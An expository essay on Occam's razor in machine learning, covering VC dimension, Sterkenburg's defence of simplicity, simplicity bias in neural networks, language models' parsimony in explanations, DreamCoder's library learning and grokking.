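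The VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3. Three points at the corners of a triangle allow eight patterns, and some line produces each of them. With any four points, there is at least one pattern that no line can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Quadratic curves, which include circles, ellipses and parabolas, have a VC dimension of 6.

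The waves y = a sin bx have unlimited capacity with two adjustable parameters, and the family sin(αx) needs only one. Suppose a point x is positive when sin(αx) is above zero, and take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With α = π, all three are positive. Adding 10π to α makes the first point negative, adding 100π makes the second negative, and adding 1,000π makes the third negative. Each addition changes only one label, so α = 1,011π makes the first and third points negative and leaves the second positive. The same method works for any number of further points (0.0001, 0.00001 and so on), because the digits of α/π can store any list of labels. The family therefore has infinite VC dimension.

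The central theorem of the field states that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For a dimension d, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

If the class contains a perfect hypothesis, a learner needs fewer examples. A 1989 bound by Blumer and colleagues implies that 3,851 examples are enough to learn a line with ε = δ = 0.05. These bounds hold even for the worst possible source of data, and learners often need far fewer examples in practice.

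The capacity of a class of hypotheses doesn't depend on how they are worded. Speakers of English and speakers of the grue language would calculate the same VC dimension for the same class. But capacity applies to classes rather than to single hypotheses. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each form a class of one, with a VC dimension of zero, so capacity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

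Some philosophers would rather not equate low capacity with simplicity, since a class of waves with one parameter seems simple despite its high capacity. Sterkenburg thinks calling low capacity simplicity is reasonable, because a low-capacity class fits few patterns. This sense of simplicity is close to what Dubova and colleagues call parsimony by constraints.

### A means to an end

Sterkenburg builds his own defence of the razor on capacity, in two papers with the same main title. The first, from 2025, contains what he calls the core argument. It has two premises:

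1. To have a guarantee that training error is close to true error, and that the best-fitting hypothesis is nearly the best in its class, a learner must use a simple class, meaning one with low capacity.
2. A learner should aim to have these guarantees.

He concludes that a learner should keep the hypothesis class simple. The first premise comes from the central theorem, and neither premise assumes that nature is simple.

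The second premise needs a limit. The simplest possible class contains a single hypothesis, such as "all mangoes are good". The shopper could accurately estimate that hypothesis's error from her sample, but she would have nothing better to choose. The true error of the hypothesis she picks is the error of the best one in her class plus any extra error from failing to pick it. A smaller class reduces this extra error but may leave out all the good hypotheses. Sterkenburg therefore advises simplicity only as far as the learner's prior knowledge allows.

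Often she knows too little to rule out much. The sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to large classes that a learner can divide into a sequence of subclasses, each with a finite VC dimension. She gives each subclass a weight w, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. She then applies a rule called structural risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis with the lowest value of

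training error + c × √((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where d is the dimension of the subclass that contains the hypothesis and c is a constant. If several subclasses contain it, she uses the smallest penalty.

Suppose the shopper gives lines and quadratic curves a weight of 1/2 each, with δ = 0.05 and, for illustration, c = 1. Her best line misclassifies 12% of the sample, and her best quadratic curve misclassifies 11%.

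| Mangoes tasted | Line | Quadratic curve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% + 8.2% = 20.2% | 11% + 9.8% = 20.8% | line |
| 100,000 | 12% + 0.8% = 12.8% | 11% + 1.0% = 12.0% | quadratic curve |

With the smaller sample, the curve's better fit could easily be luck. With the larger one, it probably isn't.

The argument for the rule has the same form as before:

1. To have such guarantees for a complex class, a learner must trade fit for simplicity.
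2. A learner should aim to have them.

The conclusion is that the learner should accept a worse fit in exchange for a simpler hypothesis. The guarantees here are weaker because their strength depends on which subclass contains the best hypothesis, and the learner doesn't know that in advance.

Sterkenburg admits he hasn't fully proved the first premise. He shows that choosing by fit alone fails for every class with an infinite VC dimension. In his proof, a third of the labels are wrong on average, and the class is so flexible that the best-fitting hypothesis reproduces many of the wrong ones. But the proof doesn't rule out other methods, such as cross-validation, in which the learner repeatedly sets aside part of the data to test hypotheses chosen on the rest.

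### No learner succeeds everywhere

The no-free-lunch theorems, which date back to work by Wolpert and Schaffer in the 1990s, explain why Bennett's weakest policies could not do best on every task. We can see why the theorems hold by using the 1,024 combinations of answers again. Suppose a learner has seen the correct verdict on 338 of them and must predict the other 686. For each way of filling in those verdicts that makes a given prediction right, there is another that differs only in that verdict and makes it wrong. So averaged over all the possibilities, she is right half the time, whether she prefers simple rules, complex rules or none in particular.

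This is consistent with the bound of 338 examples, because the bound assumed that the true rule was among the learner's 2²⁰ hypotheses, which are a minute fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory shows that a small class can be trusted if it happens to contain a good hypothesis, but not how to select such a class.

Sterkenburg accepts this and replies that a learner always begins with some beliefs she doesn't seriously doubt, and that she can use the theory to work out how to proceed from there. This is a reasonable aim, but it means giving up on showing that a preference for simplicity works whatever the world is like.

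He could better reply that the guarantee about training error holds even when the class is bad. Suppose half of all mangoes are good, regardless of colour and softness. Every hypothesis then has a true error of 50%. With 3,511 tasted mangoes and a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses, there is at least a 95% chance that none has a training error below 45%. The shopper would then see that her class had failed. If her class could fit any data, she would find a hypothesis that matched every tasted mango, but she would learn nothing from the match.

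The 95% applies before she draws the sample. It isn't the chance that the hypothesis she ends up with is good, which also depends on how probable that hypothesis was to begin with.

### Freedom to choose the order

Structural risk minimisation depends on how the learner divides her hypotheses into classes. Sterkenburg points out that its guarantees, like those for Akaike's criterion, hold only if she does this before seeing the data. But she can still choose a strange sequence of classes in advance.

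A sensible sequence of classes does not always help either. In 2022 Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco found that structural risk minimisation had a better guarantee than choosing by fit alone when the truth lay in the simpler of two subclasses, but a worse one when it lay in the more complex subclass.

Sterkenburg answers that the gains are larger than the losses. He illustrates this with lines and quadratic curves, but gives them VC dimensions of 4 and 5. With the correct values of 3 and 6, and the same weights and δ as before, the penalty if a line is best is 14% smaller than for choosing by fit among all the curves. If a line is not best, it is 4% larger. The difference between gains and losses grows with longer sequences of classes. For 100 nested classes with dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights, the penalty is smaller for the first 95 classes. It is 44% smaller for the 25th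 and 2% larger for the last.

This is a good reason to favour some small subclass, but it doesn't matter which. Suppose a learner favours 2²⁰ hypotheses that each take a million bits to describe, and gives the rest of her weight to a huge class that contains them. She gains as much if one of her favourites is best, and loses as little if none is, as she would if she favoured 2²⁰ short hypotheses. As with Gilboa and Samuelson's ranking of hypotheses, the mathematics supports having an order, but not putting short hypotheses first.

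### Norton's background facts

The philosopher John Norton argues that simplicity is not in itself a reason to prefer a hypothesis, and that appeals to it only stand in for facts about the subject. In curve fitting, he says three things must match those facts: the assumptions about how errors arise, the way of describing the curves, and the order in which to try families of curves. For instance, someone studying the water level in a harbour should try sums of waves before polynomials, even if a polynomial looks simpler, because the moon and sun raise the tides in regular cycles.

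If Norton is right, a preference for simplicity is only a disguised belief that the world is simple in some particular way. Sterkenburg replies that the preference can also be a strategy. He quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who says a strategy can't be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". Starting with small classes of hypotheses can be clever even if the truth is complex.

If the rule selects a hypothesis from an early subclass with a low training error, the shopper has some reason to trust it. If the training error is high, her early subclasses are probably bad. If the rule selects from a very late subclass, the early ones must have fitted badly enough to outweigh the penalty, which suggests that her order was wrong. In each case she knows whether to go ahead or start again, without having to believe beforehand that the truth is simple.

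I think this answers Norton's charge that the preference must be a belief about the world, but much of his account is unaffected. The facts still determine whether the early subclasses succeed and whether old and new cases come from the same source. A shopper who has to start again also needs some idea of what to try next, which the penalty can't provide.

The theory therefore justifies keeping a hypothesis class as small as prior knowledge allows, and fixing the class and its order before looking at the data. It doesn't justify believing a hypothesis because it is short. It also can't explain every success in learning, since modern neural networks often generalise well from classes far too large for these guarantees to apply.

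## What counts as simple for a neural network

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights defines a function from inputs to outputs, which is the network's hypothesis. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, using a method called stochastic gradient descent, until the network makes few mistakes on its training examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, so a huge number of functions can fit the same data.

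### Networks that fit nonsense

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how flexible these networks are. They trained each type of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and ships, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A frog might now be labelled a ship, and nothing in the photographs could help predict the labels of new ones.

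| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: accuracy on new images | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 52% | 100% | 10% |

All three networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer by only a small factor. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Networks even fitted labels for images of pure noise.

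Learning theory's guarantees require a class with limited capacity, but neural network classes can apparently fit anything. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it doesn't help to reply that training only ever reaches a small part of the class. A network confined to a small class would have had a high training error on the random labels, which is how the mango shopper could tell that her class had failed.

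The usual precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped copies of each image, do not explain the result either. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Inception network without either precaution, its accuracy on new images fell only from 89% to 86%.

A learner interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. Researchers call the interpolation benign when the learner still generalises well, which can happen even if some of the labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues randomised varying shares of the labels, the networks learned the real pattern and memorised the exceptions. They fitted every label each time, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of labels randomised.

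This makes it hard to keep the old type of guarantee, that a network's training error will approach its true error as it sees more examples. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible rule gets 20% of new cases wrong. A network with no training errors must then have a true error of at least 20%, however many examples it has seen, so no theorem can show that the two errors converge.

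Larger classes can even have lower error on new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Mikhail Belkin and others, who increased the capacity of several kinds of learner. Error on new cases first fell and then rose, as expected from classical theory, until the class was just large enough to fit all the examples. Beyond that point the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

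Countless functions fit the true CIFAR-10 labels but give nonsense on new photographs. Training rarely finds them, so something must favour functions that generalise. Even training on random labels can be useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks first trained on random labels sometimes benefited when they were then trained on new images. In other cases they did worse because their later layers had become too specialised.

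### Many weights, few functions

A network's preference for some functions over others comes partly from how its weights map to functions. A single unit with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, outputs yes if ax + by + c is above zero and no otherwise. There are 16 possible rules for two such inputs, so if all were equally common, each would turn up about 6% of the time.

If we instead pick a, b and c at random between −1 and 1, "always yes" and "always no" each turn up 27% of the time. "Yes only if both inputs are 1" turns up 2% of the time, because a and b must each be less than −c while their sum is greater than −c. "Yes if exactly one input is 1" never turns up, because no single unit can compute it.

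A larger network can compute all 16 rules, but it still has many more settings for some than for others. The share of random settings that produce a function acts as a prior that nobody has to choose. If training ends up roughly at random among the settings that fit the data, it will usually find a function that many settings produce.

### A razor of the right strength

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this prior on a problem small enough to study closely. The networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸).

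Each function's complexity was measured by writing its 128 answers in a fixed order as a string of 0s and 1s, then applying a Lempel-Ziv measure to the string. This measure comes from file compression and is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It is low for strings that keep repeating earlier chunks and high for strings that keep producing new ones.

The prior is hard to change in most networks, but Mingard and colleagues found an easy way to do it in networks whose units use tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Drawing the random weights from a wider bell curve weakens the preference for simple functions. The researchers varied the bell curve's width from 1 to 8 and sampled 100 million settings of the weights.

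At a width of 1, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity K, while the number of functions with that complexity roughly doubled:

number of functions × probability of each ≈ 2ᴷ × 2⁻ᴷ = 1

Complex functions were individually less probable than simple ones, but there were more of them. These two effects cancelled, so random weights were about as likely to give a function of one complexity as of another. If the preference for simplicity were slightly weaker, with each function's probability falling as 2^(−0.9K) for a complexity of K bits, functions with a complexity of 120 bits would together be about 1,000 times as probable as those with 20 bits.

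At a width of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produced one of them.

The researchers then chose target functions, trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. For simple targets, networks with a width of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a width of 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on the most complex ones. A learner that picked at random from all the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target.

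The networks with a width of 1 tended to settle on functions simpler than the target, while those with a width of 8 tended to settle on more complex ones. In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Raising that limit past the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's errors but made little difference to the networks with a width of 1. A strong enough preference for simple functions can therefore substitute for a small hypothesis class.

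Mingard and colleagues could predict most of these differences without considering the training method, which was another possible cause. They multiplied the prior by the chance that functions of each complexity would fit the training set, and the result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned.

The evidence from images is weaker. Networks also generalised worse on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs when the researchers increased the spread of the initial weights or added layers. But these problems were too large for the same calculation, so the researchers used a different measure of complexity, which estimates how closely packed the boundaries between a network's answers are.

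Here too, simplicity depends on the description language. If we listed the 128 cases in a scrambled order, different functions would count as simple under the Lempel-Ziv measure, even though the networks would behave exactly as before. Since every prior corresponds to a code, a network's design in effect comes with its own description language, in which functions produced by many parameter settings have short descriptions. Mingard and colleagues found that this language roughly agrees with several ordinary measures of complexity, which was not guaranteed.

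The no-free-lunch theorems imply that the agreement can't help with every problem. But Ard Louis, one of the researchers, writes in an article for the University of Oxford that the networks' success in science suggests the bias reflects something deep about the natural world.

### The bias depends on the design

If the preference comes from the map between weights and functions, engineers should be able to change it by changing the network. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift*, using untrained networks with random weights. Each network took two numbers as input. The researchers computed its output at every point of a grid and drew the result as a greyscale picture. A simple function gives a smooth picture, and a complex one looks more like static. They measured complexity in three ways, which mostly agreed: how rapidly the picture varied, the order of the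 polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed.

Much depended on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its signal before passing it on.

| Design choice | What it does | Effect on random networks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone | Simple functions at any depth and any size of weights |
| Tanh, sine or bell-curve activation | Bends the signal into an S, a wave or a bump | Complexity rises sharply with depth and larger weights |
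| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | Simple functions at any depth |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the signals in each layer to a standard range | The size of the weights stops mattering |
| Multiplicative interactions | Multiply signals by one another | More complex functions |
| Width | Sets the number of units in each layer | None |

ReLU is unusual because doubling its input doubles its output without changing the shape. With a sine activation, doubling the input produces twice as many waves over the same range.

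The researchers also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like white noise. It could be trained in the ordinary way, but it generalised so badly that it was practically useless. So a flexible network trained by gradient descent also needs a suitable bias to generalise well.

A bias towards simplicity doesn't suit every task. In another test, networks had to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by 10, 7 or 4, and say whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. The smaller the divisor, the more often the answer flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task when the divisor was 10, but with 7 and 4 they fitted the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers tuned the strength of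 the signal. Others failed even with tuning, so matching the complexity of the target helps but isn't sufficient.

A preference for simple rules can also lead a network to learn the wrong one. Teney and colleagues trained networks to estimate the value of a handwritten digit shown next to a coloured band, where the colour predicted the answer as well as the digit did. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, which researchers call shortcut learning, while those with a moderate bias learned more about the digit. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have resisted decades of engineering, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features of the training data. One of its proposals is to use a small network to detect these shortcuts.

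The same influences appeared in GPT-2, an early language model. Before training, it tended to generate repetitive, compressible sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made these sequences even simpler, while using tanh or sine made them more complex.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, then searched for the best activation function for each task. They represented each activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with that function, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the network's errors on held-out data. Each round began with new random weights, so that the function would be useful in any later network, not just one.

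For image classification, the search found almost nothing to improve. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very like GELU, a smooth variant that engineers already use widely. Years of trial and error seem to have led them to nearly the best choice for image problems.

Learned activations helped more on 16 tabular datasets, such as records with dates and categories. Ordinary ReLU networks often did worse on these than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned activations closed the gap by letting the networks' outputs change abruptly, as a tree's do. The best level of complexity varied by dataset and was low for some.

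The researchers also trained networks to predict an image's class as a number, and learned activations clearly helped. That task is rather artificial because classes such as "frog" and "ship" have no natural numerical order, and a smooth function unsurprisingly fits an arbitrary numbering poorly.

Across 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks, networks with a single learned activation averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The search for this activation used the same 22 tasks, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. All the networks were small and plain, and larger designs may already include parts that weaken the simplicity bias where it does harm.

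### Does the bias match the world?

Teney and colleagues accept that a simplicity bias works well on average. Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson argue more broadly that neural networks prefer functions and sequences with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real data mostly have low Kolmogorov complexity too. That would explain why a few designs succeed on many different problems. The no-free-lunch theorems would not rule this out, because they weight all problems equally, including patternless ones that people rarely meet.

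Wilson's recipe for benign interpolation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues report it, combines a flexible hypothesis class, training for a good fit, and a preference for simpler hypotheses among those that fit. Belkin gives a similar account in terms of smooth functions and calls it a very pure form of Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves an explanatory gap. They know of no theorem that connects generalisation to the simplicity of an individual hypothesis, which is what the new accounts refer to. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a class. They suspect that the word "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption look like a familiar principle. A theorem about the simplicity of individual hypotheses would also be hard to state, because how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it.

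They consider some results that might seem to fill the gap. Wilson cites a bound that gives shorter hypotheses a better guarantee, but they identify it as essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, and the proof also works with other weights. Other researchers have proved useful guarantees for individual networks that they could compress after training. These guarantees are strong only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in a code chosen beforehand. Engineers can check this for a particular network by compressing it. The guarantee then applies to that network, but it doesn't explain why a compressible network fitted the data.

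A bound that Mingard and colleagues use shows where the assumption enters. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. For a network drawn at random from those that fit, the error on new cases is then roughly at most

−ln P(S) / m

If random weights fit 640 examples with a probability of one in a million, the limit on the error is about 2%. For a learner with no preference among yes-or-no functions, the probability P(S) of fitting m examples is 2⁻ᵐ, so the limit is 69% for any m, which is worse than the 50% error expected from guessing. Simplicity doesn't appear in the formula. A network generalises if its design makes the data probable, and simple functions are favoured only because common designs make them probable. To explain success on photographs or speech, we still need to know why those data suit the design.

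Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible answers and endorse none. The first is that the world itself is simple, perhaps as a basic principle of the kind Chen proposes for physical laws. They find this too strong as a general claim. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but then we need independent support before we can use that simplicity to explain the success.

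Or the data may be simple because of how people make them. Scientists choose what to measure, sort it into categories and put it in a standard format, which could leave simple patterns for a network to find. This is plausible for a curated set of labelled photographs, but less so for internet text, which engineers collect with little preparation.

The remaining answer is to explain each domain separately. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that deep networks are well suited to exploiting the distinctive statistics of real images, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that follow the same mathematical law at different scales. It is unclear whether this amounts to simplicity. Teney and colleagues' experiments support treating domains separately, because the activation function that worked best for photographs was a poor choice for many tabular datasets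 and for tasks involving remainders. This approach means giving up on a single version of Occam's razor for all learning, but researchers can check its claims.

### Whether language models choose simple explanations

A network can compute a simple function and still write needlessly complicated explanations. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests which explanations language models give for small worlds of made-up creatures, chosen so that the models can't rely on what they already know.

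In one of these worlds, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also explain the same observations with three hypotheses: rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. The simplest explanation goes further beyond the observations, since it implies that gergits are rainy although nobody has observed one.

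Sun and Saparov tested GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Llama 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They counted how often each model's answer explained all the observations and how often it matched the simplest explanation exactly. They made the problems harder by adding levels to the family tree of creatures.

With one level and one missing fact, every model scored above 80% on both counts. When several facts were missing, accuracy fell from above 80% with one level to below 50% with two for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, all the models in that test still explained everything at least 20% of the time, but they hardly ever found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3, which are trained to reason at length, did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found valid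 explanations more often than the simplest ones, even when the prompt gave them a step-by-step template. Newer, more capable models may do better.

Some of the mistakes were logical errors. Models reversed a rule, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats", or mentioned creatures that weren't in the problem. Others were failures of parsimony. A model would say that all gompers are rainy and then add that dropants are rainy, which already follows because dropants are a kind of gomper, or it would repeat an observation as if it were an explanation. The sample prompts asked for hypotheses that explain all the observations but didn't ask for as few as possible, so the test measured models' default behavior more than their ability to find the simplest explanation when asked.

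Sun and Saparov also scored each answer by dividing the average number of times its hypotheses helped to explain an observation by the same average for the simplest answer. If the simplest answer has three hypotheses that each help three times, its average is 3. A rival with five hypotheses that help ten times in total averages 2, so it scores 0.67. Three people with graduate-level training in science or engineering compared three candidate answers to each of 100 questions. The score matched the majority's favourite 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length. The judges were told to prefer concise explanations, so some agreement was to be expected, but they evidently didn't take "concise" to mean "short".

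Sun and Saparov trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on problems of this kind. Training increased how often it found the simplest explanation by 11 percentage points on problems with one level, but by only 1.5 points on problems with four.

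## How a preference for simplicity shapes a learner's internal structure

A learner that prefers short descriptions gains by naming any part it uses often. Suppose Sally writes out a bus timetable with 12 symbols a day, one for each hour from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and the bus keeps the same hours from Monday to Friday. The five days take 60 symbols in full. If she calls the weekday pattern W, the definition takes 13 symbols (the name and the pattern) and the five days take 5 more, so she saves 42. In general, naming a part of L symbols that occurs n times saves

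nL − (L + n + 1)

symbols. A name for a part that occurs only once wastes 2 symbols, and a two-symbol part has to occur four times before a name for it saves anything. A learner that minimises total length will therefore name long or common parts and leave one-off details unnamed.

In *A theory of incremental compression*, Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019) consider strings with a set of describable features, such as beginning with a long run of 1s. They prove that a learner can find these features one at a time and still end up with a description close to the shortest possible.

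### A library that grows

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built DreamCoder, a system that invents such names as it learns to write programs. Each task consists of a few input-output examples, such as jumbled lists of numbers and the same lists in order, and DreamCoder searches for a program that turns each input into the right output. It starts with a small library of basic functions and gives a higher prior to programs that are shorter when written with that library's functions.

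After solving some tasks, DreamCoder looks for parts that its programs share. It adds them to the library as new functions if this reduces

length of the library + total length of the programs, rewritten to use it

It also trains a neural network on tasks it has solved and others it has made up, to predict which functions a new task will need. Then it retries the unsolved tasks with the larger library.

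Programs can share parts that are hard to see. One early program doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted 1 from every number. Both did something to each item, but this shared step became a separate piece of code only after DreamCoder rewrote the programs. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them, and DreamCoder represented them all compactly, so it could search them in minutes instead of centuries.

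New functions can build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned a function that picks out the items in a list that meet a condition, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by finding the largest number, the second largest and so on. This program makes 5 function calls and took less than 10 minutes to find. The same program written in the starting language makes 32 calls, and a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

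A larger library gives the search more options at each step, but it also makes programs shorter, which usually more than makes up for this. For example, there are about 10¹³ sequences of 10 calls with a library of 20 functions, but only about 10⁸ sequences of 5 calls with a library of 40.

DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within 10 minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. To check whether compression mattered, Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that added whole solutions to the library without looking for shared parts. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain they tried.

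### How a new name changes what is simple

Suppose Sally starts using a second bus route, and two rules fit the hours she has checked so far. The weekday pattern from the first route takes 12 symbols to write out, and the other rule takes 8. Before she named the weekday pattern W, a preference for short rules would have led her to choose the other rule. Now she can write the weekday pattern with 1 symbol, so the same preference leads her to the opposite forecast, although she has learned nothing new about the second route.

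The change may be an improvement, since routes in the same town often keep similar hours, and using the name lets her apply that experience to the new case. But if the second route is a night bus, the name will mislead her. Her measure of simplicity now depends partly on what she has already learned. Goodman's rule of entrenchment similarly favours words that people have used in many past predictions. Bennett thinks evolution has fitted vocabularies to organisms' needs.

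Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and a starting language of arithmetic and basic list operations. After 8 rounds, it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. It had also built vector operations and a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Once it had this form, it could describe either law briefly.

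The invariance theorem limits the change to about the length of the library, but that is still large for a program with 5 calls.

### From memorised answers to a procedure

Neural networks don't have a list of named functions, but engineers can put a price on their weights. With weight decay, a common training method, the network minimises

error on the training examples + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

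where α sets the strength of the penalty. If two networks give the same answers, the one with smaller weights has the lower total.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the effect on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to learn addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

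The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It uses five circles, on which counting up by 1 moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places around the 113 positions. For the numbers a and b, the score of a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over those five values of k. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. On any single circle, two wrong answers come very close, with a cosine of 0.998, but they aren't the same two on every circle, so the sum separates them from the right one. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five components from the network's output, it did no better than chance. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than before.

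They also tracked how this procedure developed:

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training answers | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular procedure forms, and the weights shrink | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade, and the weights shrink sharply | Rises suddenly |

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built the procedure, while it was removing the memorised answers. In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalised.

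Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the penalty favours the procedure. Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its error by giving those answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights. The researchers call a mechanism efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but a general procedure already covers the new ones. Similarly, a table with 4 symbols per answer is shorter than a 400-symbol rule for fewer than 100 answers and longer for more than 100. Generalisation is delayed when the general procedure is more efficient but slower to learn.

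To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned the general procedure did not.

The theory also predicts that training should favour memorisation when there are few enough examples. The researchers took networks that had learned every pair and continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, and this threshold was the same for every penalty strength they tried. So the preference for simplicity that helps a network build a general procedure can also destroy that procedure. In 200 further runs with slightly more examples than the estimated threshold, at least 6 networks generalised only partially, which suggests that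 memorisation and the general procedure were both contributing to their outputs.

### What the weight penalty doesn't explain

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete, because other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay. They suspected that gradient descent has a similar preference. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a different account, in which grokking occurs because networks are slow to learn useful features. The experiments behind that account used ordinary gradient descent with no penalty, and showed that the weights don't have to shrink for grokking to occur.

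The delay also appears in much simpler systems. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports it even in linear estimators, which only multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the delay depends on the starting weights, the signal strength, the amount of data and any penalty.

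A late jump in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has replaced memorised answers with a general procedure. For modular addition, the evidence for this change comes from looking inside the network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites earlier findings that stronger penalties reliably make networks generalise sooner. But a penalty doesn't determine which procedure a network learns. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could make networks learn different mechanisms for the same task.

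### Ignoring better evidence

A preference for simplicity can also make a network ignore useful evidence. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is enough except for polar bears. Shape almost always works but requires a more complicated rule, so a network that prefers simple rules can ignore it.

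One way to measure a feature's simplicity is to count the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. In one artificial dataset, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to classify every example correctly. For one number, a single cut separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, which took four cuts to separate.

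The researchers then shuffled the values of some features among the examples to see which ones the trained networks used. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but barely changed when they shuffled all the other 49. Networks also relied only on the digit in images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck.

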